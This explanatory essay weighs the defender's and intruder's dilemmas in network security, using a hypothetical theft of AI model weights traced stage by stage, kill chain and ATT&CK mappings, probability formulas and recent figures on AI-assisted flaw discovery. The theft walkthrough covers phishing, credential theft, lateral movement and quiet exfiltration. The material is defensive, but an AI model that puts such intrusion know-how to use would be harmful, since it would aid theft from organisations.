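# The defender's dilemma versus the intruder's dilemma

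## How a network theft proceeds, from first access to stolen data

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers. The files worth stealing are usually on a different machine from the one the intruder entered through, so the intruder must then find them, gain permission to read them, copy them and get the copy out. Security professionals have two opposing sayings about who has the harder job. The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender must close them all. The intruder's dilemma is the claim that an intruder must avoid detection at every stage, while the defender needs to detect the intruder at only one.

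### What the thief wants

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough. They are stored in files and can be copied like any other data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles them out because they are the product of all the expensive inputs: computing time, training data and refinements of method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs, but still needs hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (how the numbers fit together), which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

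*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method, by contrast, is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The thief needs a full copy of the weights, because a model passes its input through one layer after another and half the file is mostly useless. The owner still has the original after the theft, so there is no missing file to reveal it.

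The number of weights, which developers call parameters, and the precision of each number together fix the size of the file. Take 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each:

1.8 × 10^12 × 16 = 2.88 × 10^13 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bytes = 3.6 terabytes

That would fit on a single portable drive. Real models are roughly this size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which by the same arithmetic comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the format also stores scaling factors. The amount of data a thief must move depends on the number of bits per parameter as well as the parameter count, though using fewer bits can make a model less accurate.

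A company that never needed to use such a file could keep it on a machine with no network connection. Commercial models have to be available to customers online, and RAND notes that this limits how far their owners can isolate them.

### One theft, stage by stage

Suppose a group of professional thieves wants the weights of a model belonging to an AI company with a few hundred staff.

The thieves begin with reconnaissance, mostly by reading conference programmes, mailing lists and job advertisements for names, email addresses and hints about the software the company runs. They pick an engineer who is due to speak at a conference and register a web domain that resembles the organisers'. Almost none of this touches the company's machines, though its website may log an odd visitor. A defender who monitors new domain registrations could also spot the lookalike before any email goes out, as a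 detection engineer points out in Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*.

Next the intruders need a foothold, a first working access to one machine or account inside the network. The engineer receives an email about speaker arrangements with a document attached. The document exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, installs a small remote-control program, and then displays a genuine form. In March 2009 five people at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin received an email about an aeronautics conference with a PDF built to do the same, using a form copied from the professional association's website. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, analyses the case. From this stage on, the intruders leave traces on the company's own equipment, including the email, a new file on the laptop, an unfamiliar program running,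 and the short messages that program sends to an outside server. The 2009 program was designed to send its messages as valid web requests, like those a browser produces.

The engineer's account can't open the weights, so the thieves try to gain privileges, meaning permissions beyond those of the account they hold. They might exploit a second flaw to become the laptop's administrator, then search its memory for passwords left there by other people, such as a support technician. An unfamiliar program reading the memory where the operating system keeps passwords stands out fairly clearly, provided the laptop is set to record it.

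The intruders use the technician's password to log in to other machines and accounts in the same network. This step, called lateral movement, leaves fainter traces because the login records show a real account and a correct password. Only the context of the login, such as the hour or the machine it comes from, may look odd. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that legitimate credentials used with the system's own tools may be stealthier than remote-access tools that intruders install. In 2011, Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network using valid credentials. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity recalls in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team at first thought the intruder was a new person in the department.

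To find the weights, the thieves run commands that list machines, folders and permissions, which technicians also run all the time. In the next stage, collection, they copy the files to a machine they control inside the network, split them into pieces and encrypt the pieces. A log of file access would show an account reading terabytes it has never touched before, and the receiving machine loses 3.6 terabytes of free disk space. Both events are large, but they stand out less because the servers that run the model also read the whole file whenever they load it.

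The last step is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the victim's network, perhaps to rented storage at a cloud provider that the victim also uses. Encryption hides the content, but network equipment can still record how much data left, when, and to what address. Some companies also limit how much data can leave. The thieves can send the data quickly or spread the transfer over weeks. An alarm raised after all the data has arrived is too late to prevent the loss.

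### The two standard stage models

Hutchins and colleagues took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Their version for intrusions has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious attachment), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (the remote-control link), and actions on objectives. To plan with the model, a defender draws up a table with a row for each phase and enters the company's means of detecting, blocking or slowing an intruder there. Empty cells show gaps in the company's defenses.

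It also gives defenders a way to learn from attempts that failed. Twenty days after the conference email, the same intruders sent Lockheed Martin a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. They had changed the sender, the subject and the exploit, but they reused the remote-control program, the server it reported to and an internet address from their second attempt. The defenders had all three on record and stopped the email at delivery.

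The other model, ATT&CK, comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises in a heavily monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. To score the exercises, both teams needed a common list of what intruders do, which became ATT&CK. It lists intruders' goals, called tactics, and the techniques for reaching each goal, drawn largely from reported incidents. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 edition has 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Defenders use ATT&CK to check which behaviours they could detect, and analysts use it as a shared vocabulary. For instance, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from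 the AI company Anthropic, sorts real attacks by people using AI into ATT&CK's categories.

The invented theft fits the two models as follows, with the tactics as they stand in MITRE's current list.

| Stage of the theft | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| Foothold | Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | Initial access, execution, persistence, command and control |
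| Gaining privileges | Actions on objectives | Privilege escalation, credential access |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement |
| Finding and collecting the data | Actions on objectives | Discovery, collection |
| Exfiltration | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

The first six of the kill chain's seven phases are over once the thieves have a working foothold. The seventh covers everything afterwards, which in a theft may be most of the work. ATT&CK divides that part much more finely. Its first version treated collection as part of exfiltration, but Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE separated the two because defenders can detect them in different places and because time may pass between them. The table omits three tactics. Stealth and defense impairment (blinding or disabling the monitoring) go on throughout an intrusion, and impact (destroying or manipulating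 systems and data) is not part of a quiet theft.

The number of chances a defender gets depends on the route the intruder takes through a particular network and on which steps the defender can observe, so it is not fixed at seven or fifteen.

### From a trace to an eviction

Detection starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, programs started, files opened and connections made. Defenders use software to gather these logs in one place and correlate them (NSA, 2025). Lockheed Martin (2015) counted 1.75 billion sensor events a day, or about 20,000 a second, in a network with 145,000 managed desktops.

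No staff can read that, so software makes the first pass. It raises an alert, a signal that something may be wrong, when events match a rule or depart far enough from the usual pattern. An alert with no intruder behind it is a false positive, and to limit these, defenders deliberately set no alerts for many real traces of intruders. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are on the network, but people also run it to fix a bad connection. Strom and colleagues advise recording its use without alerting an analyst each time. They say much the same about logins with valid accounts, which rarely justify an alert without further context. Thieves using the technician's stolen password could therefore leave a complete record of their movements without ever setting off an alert.

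Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches them and responds. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) lists triage, deciding which alerts deserve attention, in its first group of SOC duties. Suppose an alert fires because the technician's account logged in to a storage server at three in the morning. An analyst looks at what else the account did that night and perhaps rings the technician. If the technician was asleep, an intruder used the account. The SOC still knows very little, since a detection typically exposes one phase of an intrusion. As Hutchins and colleagues stress, all the earlier phases have already succeeded by then, and analysts must work backwards to reconstruct them.

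The immediate response is to disable the account, disconnect the affected machines from the network and block the outside server. Removing the intruders altogether, called eviction, is harder because the security operations center must first find every machine and account they control. If it misses one, it has warned them and left them a way back in. The time between the intruders' first access and their discovery is called the dwell time.

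A company can test its defences without waiting for a real theft by hiring or authorising a red team to attack it. Strom and colleagues define the red team's task as reaching the objective of an operation without being detected, so the exercise tests the SOC's ability to detect intruders as well as the defences meant to keep them out.

### What a state adds

The thieves so far are competent criminals. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions. The third class corresponds to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The fourth, standard work for a leading intelligence service, corresponds to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The fifth corresponds to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that their state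 has developed over decades. It includes only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

A state with enough time can spread its steps so far apart that the traces never sit close together in the logs. It can also pay for purpose-built tools, including exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Hutchins and colleagues base the kill chain partly on the premise that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical, and such reuse exposed the 2009 intruders. The premise is weaker for a service with a billion dollars to spend on a single target, because it has much less need to economise.

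States can also recruit people. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. Insiders can also act without a state (RAND puts the disgruntled employee in its third class), but a state is better able to find or plant the right one. An employee with permission to read the weights doesn't need a foothold or a stolen password. If the same employee can carry a drive out of the building, the theft doesn't require exfiltration over the network either, so it skips most of the six stages.

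It is hard to know how often any of this happens. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known cases overrepresent operations that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to how often such operations go unnoticed.

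## The defender's dilemma: one hole is enough

The idea that an attacker needs to succeed only once originated outside computing. On 12 October 1984 the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group then fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, set off a bomb in the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying. It killed five people and left Thatcher unhurt. In a statement quoted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA told her afterwards that "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always". According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber had hidden the device in room 629 on a long timer 24 days earlier. So the IRA had got a bomb past the hotel's security and still missed its main target.

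The IRA was talking about repeated attempts on one person over the years. The computer security version is usually about many holes open at the same time.

### Howard and LeBlanc's four principles

The second edition of *Writing Secure Code* (December 2002), a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft, lists four principles under the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma." The online bookseller O'Reilly reproduces them. One is "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The others are that defenders can prepare only for known attacks while attackers can look for unknown flaws, that defenders must stay alert all the time while attackers choose when to strike, and that attackers can ignore rules that defenders must follow.

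In *Writing Secure Code*, a long and critical review of the book, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (2003) calls the principle about unknown attacks "an excellent example of why you need a design basis". In engineering, a design basis is the stated set of conditions that a structure must withstand. Cohen doesn't explain his argument there, but a later complaint makes it clearer. The manual has separate chapters on several kinds of malicious input, and Cohen thinks most of them describe the same fault: programs let incoming data act as instructions. A programmer who keeps data and instructions apart everywhere closes a whole family of holes, including ones that no attacker has found yet. If Cohen is right, defenders can guard against some unknown attacks without finding and closing each hole separately.

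Cohen's only response to the principle about rules is to ask, "what rules are those?" One answer is that the law generally forbids a company to break into its attackers' computers, but that has little to do with how many holes a program has.

### What RAND's security chiefs believed

By 2015 the phrase was familiar enough to be the title of a RAND report, *The Defender's Dilemma*. For the report, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computer security. Most of them felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. One thought things might improve within two years, and another within five.

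The one-hole argument isn't among the security chiefs' reasons that Libicki and colleagues list. The chiefs said that attackers were clever, patient and greedy, that they shared intelligence with each other, and that they could buy parts of an attack in criminal markets. All of this could be true even of a network with very few ways in. The 18 interviews also don't show who is winning. Libicki and colleagues found their subjects through informal contacts and through the study's sponsor, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, and they warn that the sample is too small and too unsystematic for statistics.

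Libicki and colleagues themselves describe many attacks as having two important stages. The attackers first get into an ordinary user's computer, then use it to move through the network to their real target. Their model of an organisation's losses gives each stage a number between 0 and 1. External hardness (E) measures how well the organisation keeps attackers from getting a foothold, and internal hardness (I) how well it keeps a foothold from turning into serious harm. The chance of a successful attack is then:

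(1 − E) × (1 − I)

If either number is 1, the attack fails. An organisation with perfect internal hardness could let intruders in every week and lose nothing.

Supporters of the slogan could also quote a remark in the report. Libicki and colleagues reason that most hackers weigh effort against gain, so an organisation can often protect itself by being more trouble than it is worth. Against a determined state intelligence service, though, a system "has to get fairly close to impenetrability to be secure". This is one of the study's starting assumptions, and the interviews don't test it. It seems plausible for a service that wants one particular file and won't settle for somebody else's. But in the model, either kind of hardness can make a system nearly impenetrable. An organisation that stops 90% of attempts at the edge and 99% of the remainder inside lets through one in a thousand.

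### The claim as premises and a formula

Practitioners now tend to put the slogan as a complaint about perfection: defenders have to be right every time and the attacker only once. That is how the security executive Lenny Zeltser words it before arguing against it, in Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*. To reach the conclusion that the attacker has the easier job, the argument needs four premises:

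1. There are many ways in.
2. The defender cannot close them all.
3. Any one way in is enough for the attacker's goal.
4. Failed tries cost the attacker little.

An attacker who was badly set back by each failure couldn't work through a long list of possible holes. An attacker loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, but a failed attempt with a secret exploit may reveal the exploit to the defender.

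The first two premises have a simple mathematical form. Let e be the chance that one possible way in works, and n the number of such ways. Each fails with probability 1 − e, so all n fail with probability (1 − e)^n, and the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose each way in has only a 0.1% chance of working and there are 1,000 of them. Then:

1 − 0.999^1000 = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

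So a defender who is 99.9% reliable at every single point still lets the attacker in 63% of the time.

| Number of ways in (n) | Chance of entry if e = 0.1% | Chance of entry if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

When e is small, the chance of entry depends almost entirely on e times n, the expected number of ways in that work. Closing 900 of the 1,000 ways cuts that chance from 63% to 9.5%, and so does making each of them a tenth as likely to work. Defenders therefore benefit from closing even some of the holes. The slogan's advice to close every hole is right only if a remaining hole is nearly certain to work, as an unpatched flaw with a published exploit might be, or if the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

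*Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, extends the formula by deriving e from the layers of defence on each path. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one succeeds is the 9.5% in the table. Adding layers lowers the attacker's overall chance, and adding paths raises it. The paper calls its figures illustrative and says that nobody can measure the variables cleanly. Both caveats apply equally to the 63%.

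### What the formula assumes

The formula gives every way in the same chance of working. Real ones differ enormously, and attackers look for the easy ones. The Cloud Security Alliance invents a company that keeps its production data with a cloud provider. A direct attack on the database has to get past a patched flaw, a separated network and encryption, for a combined chance of one in a billion. The other path is to phish a developer whose home computer has the company's cloud passwords saved in its browser:

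0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

The chance that at least one path works is also about 0.045%. Removing the database path altogether would make the company no safer in practice. The number of holes closed is therefore a poor measure of security unless one also knows which holes they were.

The formula also treats the ways in as independent, like separate rolls of a die, but many aren't. If a thousand laptops run the same version of the same program, a flaw in it exposes all of them. Suppose the 1,000 ways in form ten groups of 100, and each group has a 0.1% chance of being entirely open and is otherwise entirely closed. The chance of entry is then 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 were independent. However, an attacker who succeeds gets a hundred machines at once. Shared dependencies can also help the defender because one measure, such as requiring a second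 proof of identity at every login, may block many paths.

Two further assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that the attacker can try all n ways without a failure reducing the odds of later attempts, though a defender who notices an attempt may tighten security. The second, implicit in the slogan, is that an attacker who gets in will get what they came for, although the formula gives only the chance of getting in.

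### Whether the defender can close the holes

It is hard to dispute that there are many ways in. The public catalogue of software flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each disclosed flaw its own number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, though another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. No company is exposed to nearly that many, because a flaw only puts a company at risk if it runs the affected software, an attacker can reach that software, and somebody turns the flaw into a working attack. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But there are also ways in that no catalogue of software flaws lists, such as the developer's home computer in the example above or a bribed employee.

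The Cloud Security Alliance has a short argument for why defenders can't close every hole. Let V be the number of exploitable flaws open at a given moment, ν the number that appear per month, and α the rate at which defenders fix them. The number open changes at the rate:

dV/dt = ν − αV

The number of open flaws settles where the two terms balance, at V = ν/α. Since 1/α is the average time a flaw stays open, V is the number of new flaws per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. A company that acquires 100 exploitable flaws a month and takes two months to fix each will have about 200 open at any time. If it halves the delay, it will have about 100. The number reaches zero only if new flaws stop appearing or fixes take no time.

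Fixes take time because companies have to test a patch before installing it on systems they depend on. The association estimates that fixing a critical flaw in a data centre takes 30 to 100 days in total, and assumes that attackers start within a week. These are a practitioner's estimates, and a week looks too pessimistic as a general rule. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports from VulnCheck's data that among flaws known to have been exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that patched within 60 days would have been in time for more than half of these flaws, but too late for the 23% that attackers were exploiting on or before the day of publication.

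The premise holds, but it has less force than it seems to, because patching is only one way to close a hole. A company can also switch off an old system, which removes every flaw in it, or cut the connection attackers would use to reach it. The association's author, a consultant, has seen well-run organisations shrink the area they must defend to 40–50% of its original size this way. That is one person's impression, and even the smaller area leaves plenty to attack.

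### AI on both sides of the search

CVE recorded 48,150 flaws in all of 2025, so the 2026 count had more than doubled that total with weeks left in the year. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. Most of these flaws already existed, so the increase doesn't mean that software suddenly got worse. Finding a flaw changes only who knows about it, so the effect depends on who finds it first and what they do next.

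The Cloud Security Alliance writes the share of hidden flaws that attackers find first as:

μ_a / (μ_a + μ_d)

Here μ_a and μ_d are the speeds at which attackers and defenders discover flaws. If defenders search three times as fast as attackers, attackers find a quarter of the flaws first. If AI then makes both sides ten times faster, that share doesn't change. The effect of AI therefore depends on which side gains more from it and on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find.

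Some defenders fix flaws very quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found 271 security flaws in it, and the company fixed them all in a single release. Mozilla writes its own code and has the staff and systems to ship updates constantly. Much of the world's open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, is maintained by volunteers who often lack both. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses Mythos to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

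That comparison makes the project look worse than it is. The ledger covers only open-source software, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026), so it misses whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Later figures are also better, though still only about one in eight vulnerabilities had a confirmed patch. By 30 November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The 18,000 issues in the title were in Anthropic's own systems, which it could fix without waiting for anyone else.

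Attackers have the same kind of help. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit got around the second login check in a widely used administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in how they built it probably hindered them, and Google told the maker in time for a patch.

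So far, attackers seem to gain more from flaws that are already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI has changed the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the totals). Exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. That leaves roughly 2.5 a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026 that were public before anyone attacked them. Zero-days are still the majority in Google's data, but flaws that were already public account for most of the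 growth.

Google's analysts suggest a possible reason, which is that an attacker can have an AI model compare a program before and after a patch, find the flaw that was repaired and write an exploit for it. Each patch therefore protects the customers who install it promptly, but may also help attackers target those who don't. Anthropic is nonetheless pressing software makers to move faster. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before Anthropic discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious cases and 45 for the rest.

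Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the figures for the first half of the year, thinks AI has so far been more likely to help defenders. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws he could trace to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. The number exploited within 31 days of publication had stayed at roughly 200 even as disclosures rose sharply. This is decent evidence against the prediction that AI would immediately cause mass exploitation. The longer-term outlook is less comforting, because if the share exploited stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited will eventually double too. Software makers that can release updates quickly are probably safer than they were a year ago, while organisations that are slow to install other people's patches are probably less safe.

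### A foothold is not the goal

Suppose one of the thousand ways in works. In the theft of model weights described earlier, the intruders now control an engineer's laptop, but they still have to reach the weights and get them out. The premise that one way in is enough equates this foothold with the theft. Zeltser likewise complains that the slogan leaves out most of what an attacker has to do.

The RAND model shows how much difference this makes. Take the 63% chance of entry, and suppose that the company's internal defences stop four footholds out of five:

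0.632 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.126

The chance that the weights are stolen is about 13%. It rises to 63% only if internal hardness is set to zero, as "one hole is enough" assumes. The Cloud Security Alliance avoids this mistake by counting complete paths to the attacker's objective, with all the layers on each path, instead of counting holes. One complete path is enough for a theft, as it is for any crime, but that doesn't mean such a path is easy to find.

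Howard and LeBlanc had better grounds for their version because they were writing about programs. An attacker who uses a flaw to take control of a program can immediately do whatever the program could do, including reading the data it handles, so getting in brings the attacker close to the goal. Their version fits a network of thousands of machines less well, because an attacker who gets into the network is further from the goal.

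In a flat network, every machine can connect to every other, so an intruder who gets into any laptop can connect directly to the server with the valuable files. A thousand machines in such a network have 499,500 possible connections between pairs. If the company divides them into ten zones of 100, there are 49,500 connections within zones, plus the few it allows between them. But the association warns that a company can leave gaps in these divisions. It can block the network route between two systems and forget that an account on one still has permission to use the other, or make an exception for an urgent job and never remove it. CISA's red teams have gone from a first foothold to an organisation's sensitive systems in networks without effective divisions.

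A single all-powerful account has a similar effect. An intruder who starts with an administrator account that can read every file and change every permission has no more privileges to gain and little need for lateral movement. Companies often create such accounts for convenience. Zeltser recommends sending all logins through one central service so that the company can apply strong checks in one place. This removes many weak entrances, but whoever takes over that service, or the account that runs it, may have access to everything behind it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the company protects the service and that account.

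The slogan is closest to true when the data is directly exposed. Companies sometimes mistakenly leave cloud storage open to the internet or publish a password to it, and attackers constantly scan the large cloud providers for both. Someone who finds an open store of weights can download the file without first taking over a laptop or crossing a network.

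## The intruder's dilemma: one detection is enough

An intruder who breaks into an engineer's laptop must still take several steps to complete the theft, and a defender could notice any of them. Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in monitoring networks for intruders, named this the intruder's dilemma in May 2009. He was arguing with Dave Aitel and other subscribers to Aitel's mailing list, Daily Dave. Aitel's company, Immunity, sold software for testing networks by breaking into them.

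### The dispute on Daily Dave

The two men had disagreed for years about whether looking for intruders was worth the effort. In 2006 Aitel told the list that intrusion detection technology "isn't relevant to a security discussion in this day and age". A subscriber named Kevin called this an extremist view, though he granted that most companies using the technology wouldn't use it properly. He recommended Bejtlich's blog for a better answer.

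In *Palladium, Memory Forensics, Clouds*, Aitel (2009) predicted that memory forensics, which searches a computer's working memory for traces of malicious software, wouldn't get far. He argued that the people who make forensic tools have to counter "every tiny thing" done by a rootkit's author. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder deep in the operating system. He also thought that any tool thorough enough to catch attack code would produce too many false positives.

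James Butler (2009), in *Re: Palladium, Memory Forensics, Clouds*, replied that a detector doesn't have to catch every tiny thing, "just some things". His example was Immunity's own attack tool. When he last looked at it, the tool hid its network connections by intercepting requests inside Windows, and the interception stood out in memory. Butler admitted that a skilled programmer could disguise it better, but only with far more work.

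Bejtlich (2009) posted *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* on his blog the same week, probably in answer to Aitel's message. He compared the claim that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole enterprise with the claim that a defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence "in order to initiate incident response". An indicator is any observable trace, such as an unfamiliar program or an odd login. Bejtlich thought the second claim held even for a single computer, because an intruder leaves many kinds of trace there, and he expected the chance of discovery to grow as the intruder spread to other machines.

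Bejtlich's version is more modest than the slogan it later became. One detection starts a response, which may not save the data. He also conceded that in most places, an intruder with a foothold can quickly take over the rest of the network. And detection depends on visibility, meaning how much of the activity on the organization's computers and network the security team can observe. The team often can't decide that for itself because other departments own the machines. Bejtlich hoped his argument would help security teams persuade their employers to give them that visibility.

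### Bianco's five lies

David Bianco, a specialist in detecting intrusions, made the same case under the name "attacker's dilemma". In *Five Lies and a Truth*, the slides for a talk, Bianco (2021) objects that the defender's dilemma covers only the initial point of entry. He argues that companies that build their whole security programme on it waste resources and demoralise their staff, but he gives no evidence for that harm in the slides. He does challenge the slogan's assumptions one at a time, and a second version, *Five Lies & a Truth* (Bianco, 2022), has the same list.

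| What Bianco calls a lie | His reply |
|---|---|
| Defence and offence are separate | A defender who responds quickly to an indicator makes the attacker spend effort replacing it |
| Defenders must be on duty 24 hours a day | "Kind of true", but automation helps, and defenders can learn and improve between attacks |
| Defenders have to play fair | Defenders can deceive attackers, and technology makes this easy on a large scale |
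| Nobody can defend against zero-days | An exploit gives only a foothold, and defenders can look for what the attacker does next |
| Defenders have to get it right every time | An attack has many phases, and the attacker must evade detection at every one |

The last four match the four principles in Howard and LeBlanc's 2002 programming manual, though Bianco doesn't mention the book in his slides. His reply about fairness also partly answers Fred Cohen's question about which rules defenders must follow. A company can leave a fake password or weight file on its own computers. No employee has a reason to use either, so anyone who does is suspicious.

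"Lie" is too strong a word for some of these claims. Round-the-clock staffing matters more to a defender who relies on detection, because an alert at three in the morning is little use if nobody responds until nine. The reply about zero-days works for an exploit that gives an intruder access to a laptop, but it doesn't help much if the flaw is in the server that holds the data.

### What other practitioners thought

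By 2014 Aitel had softened towards the defenders. In *C2*, a message to the list on 3 March, Aitel (2014) called the old slogan "rather facetious" and said the difference between the two sides blurs for defenders who use leading techniques. He had just heard some large companies describe their continuous monitoring and was impressed.

Two replies that day took the idea in different directions. Dan Guido (2014), in *C2*, wrote that attackers have limited resources and can't invest equally in every means of getting in, staying in and controlling what they have taken over. He wanted to force an "attacker's dilemma" on them, meaning a hard choice about where to invest, whereas Bianco's dilemma was about detection. Dominique Brezinski, quoted in al bell (2014), in *Re: C2*, thought the defender's real dilemma was choosing what to record. He believed that a couple of data sources, properly combined,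 would give defenders all the information they needed, and that most defenders weren't using them.

A sharper exchange followed eight days later, over a blog post Bejtlich had written in February. Aitel had called storing large amounts of network traffic "insanely expensive." Bejtlich answered in TaoSecurity's *The Limits of Tool- and Tactics-Centric Thinking* (2014) that his team at a previous employer had installed hundreds of monitoring sensors on a very small budget, using free software, on connections carrying several gigabits a second.

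In *APT*, Andreas Lindh (2014) accepted that much of what Bejtlich said was technically true but denied that it described ordinary companies. He asked how big Bejtlich's team had been, and pointed out that someone with the right skills has to analyse all that data. In most cases, he wrote, companies ran security systems on their default settings, and a defender looked at the console between meetings, "if ever". He guessed that 10% of organisations decrypted their traffic to inspect it, and thought even that was probably far too high.

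J. Oquendo, who had set up defences for client companies, was just as doubtful in *Re: APT* (2014). He argued that no company had the resources to chase every anomaly, because if any did, intruders wouldn't have stayed in networks for years. He described an attacker who hides small pieces of stolen data in an employee's ordinary connections to eBay, and was sure Bejtlich's sensors would never piece the data together.

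These are the impressions of a few experienced people more than a decade ago, and Lindh's 10% is openly a guess. Lindh and Oquendo disagreed with Bejtlich about how often a typical defender would notice a trace of an intruder, but neither denied that intruders leave traces. The intruder's dilemma depends heavily on how often defenders notice them.

### The chance of staying undetected

Let d be the chance that the defender detects the intruder at one stage, and k the number of stages. Detection here means that somebody realises there is an intruder. A log entry that nobody reads doesn't count. The intruder gets through one stage unnoticed with probability 1 − d, and through all k stages with probability:

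(1 − d)^k

This assumes that every stage has the same d and that the stages are independent of each other. For ten stages:

- d = 1%: 0.99^10 = 0.904
- d = 10%: 0.9^10 = 0.349
- d = 20%: 0.8^10 = 0.107

The table gives the chance of escaping detection for other numbers of stages as well.

| Number of stages (k) | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 33% |
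| 10 | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 1% |

If d is 1%, the defender still needs only one detection, but an intruder who goes through ten stages has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The chance of detection reaches one half after 69 stages, compared with seven if d is 10% and four if d is 20%. In Lindh's typical company, with its unread console, d is probably about 1% or lower. For Bejtlich's old team it may have been closer to 10% or 20%, although neither man measured it.

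Real stages differ in how visible they are, in which case the chance of escape is the product of the separate chances. Suppose nine stages have a 1% chance of detection and one has a 50% chance:

0.99^9 × 0.5 = 0.457

Together, the nine weak stages lower the intruder's chance of escape only from 50% to 46%. So a defender may do better to watch one revealing event closely than ten events badly. This fits Brezinski's view that the difficulty is choosing what to record.

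### Both claims in one expression

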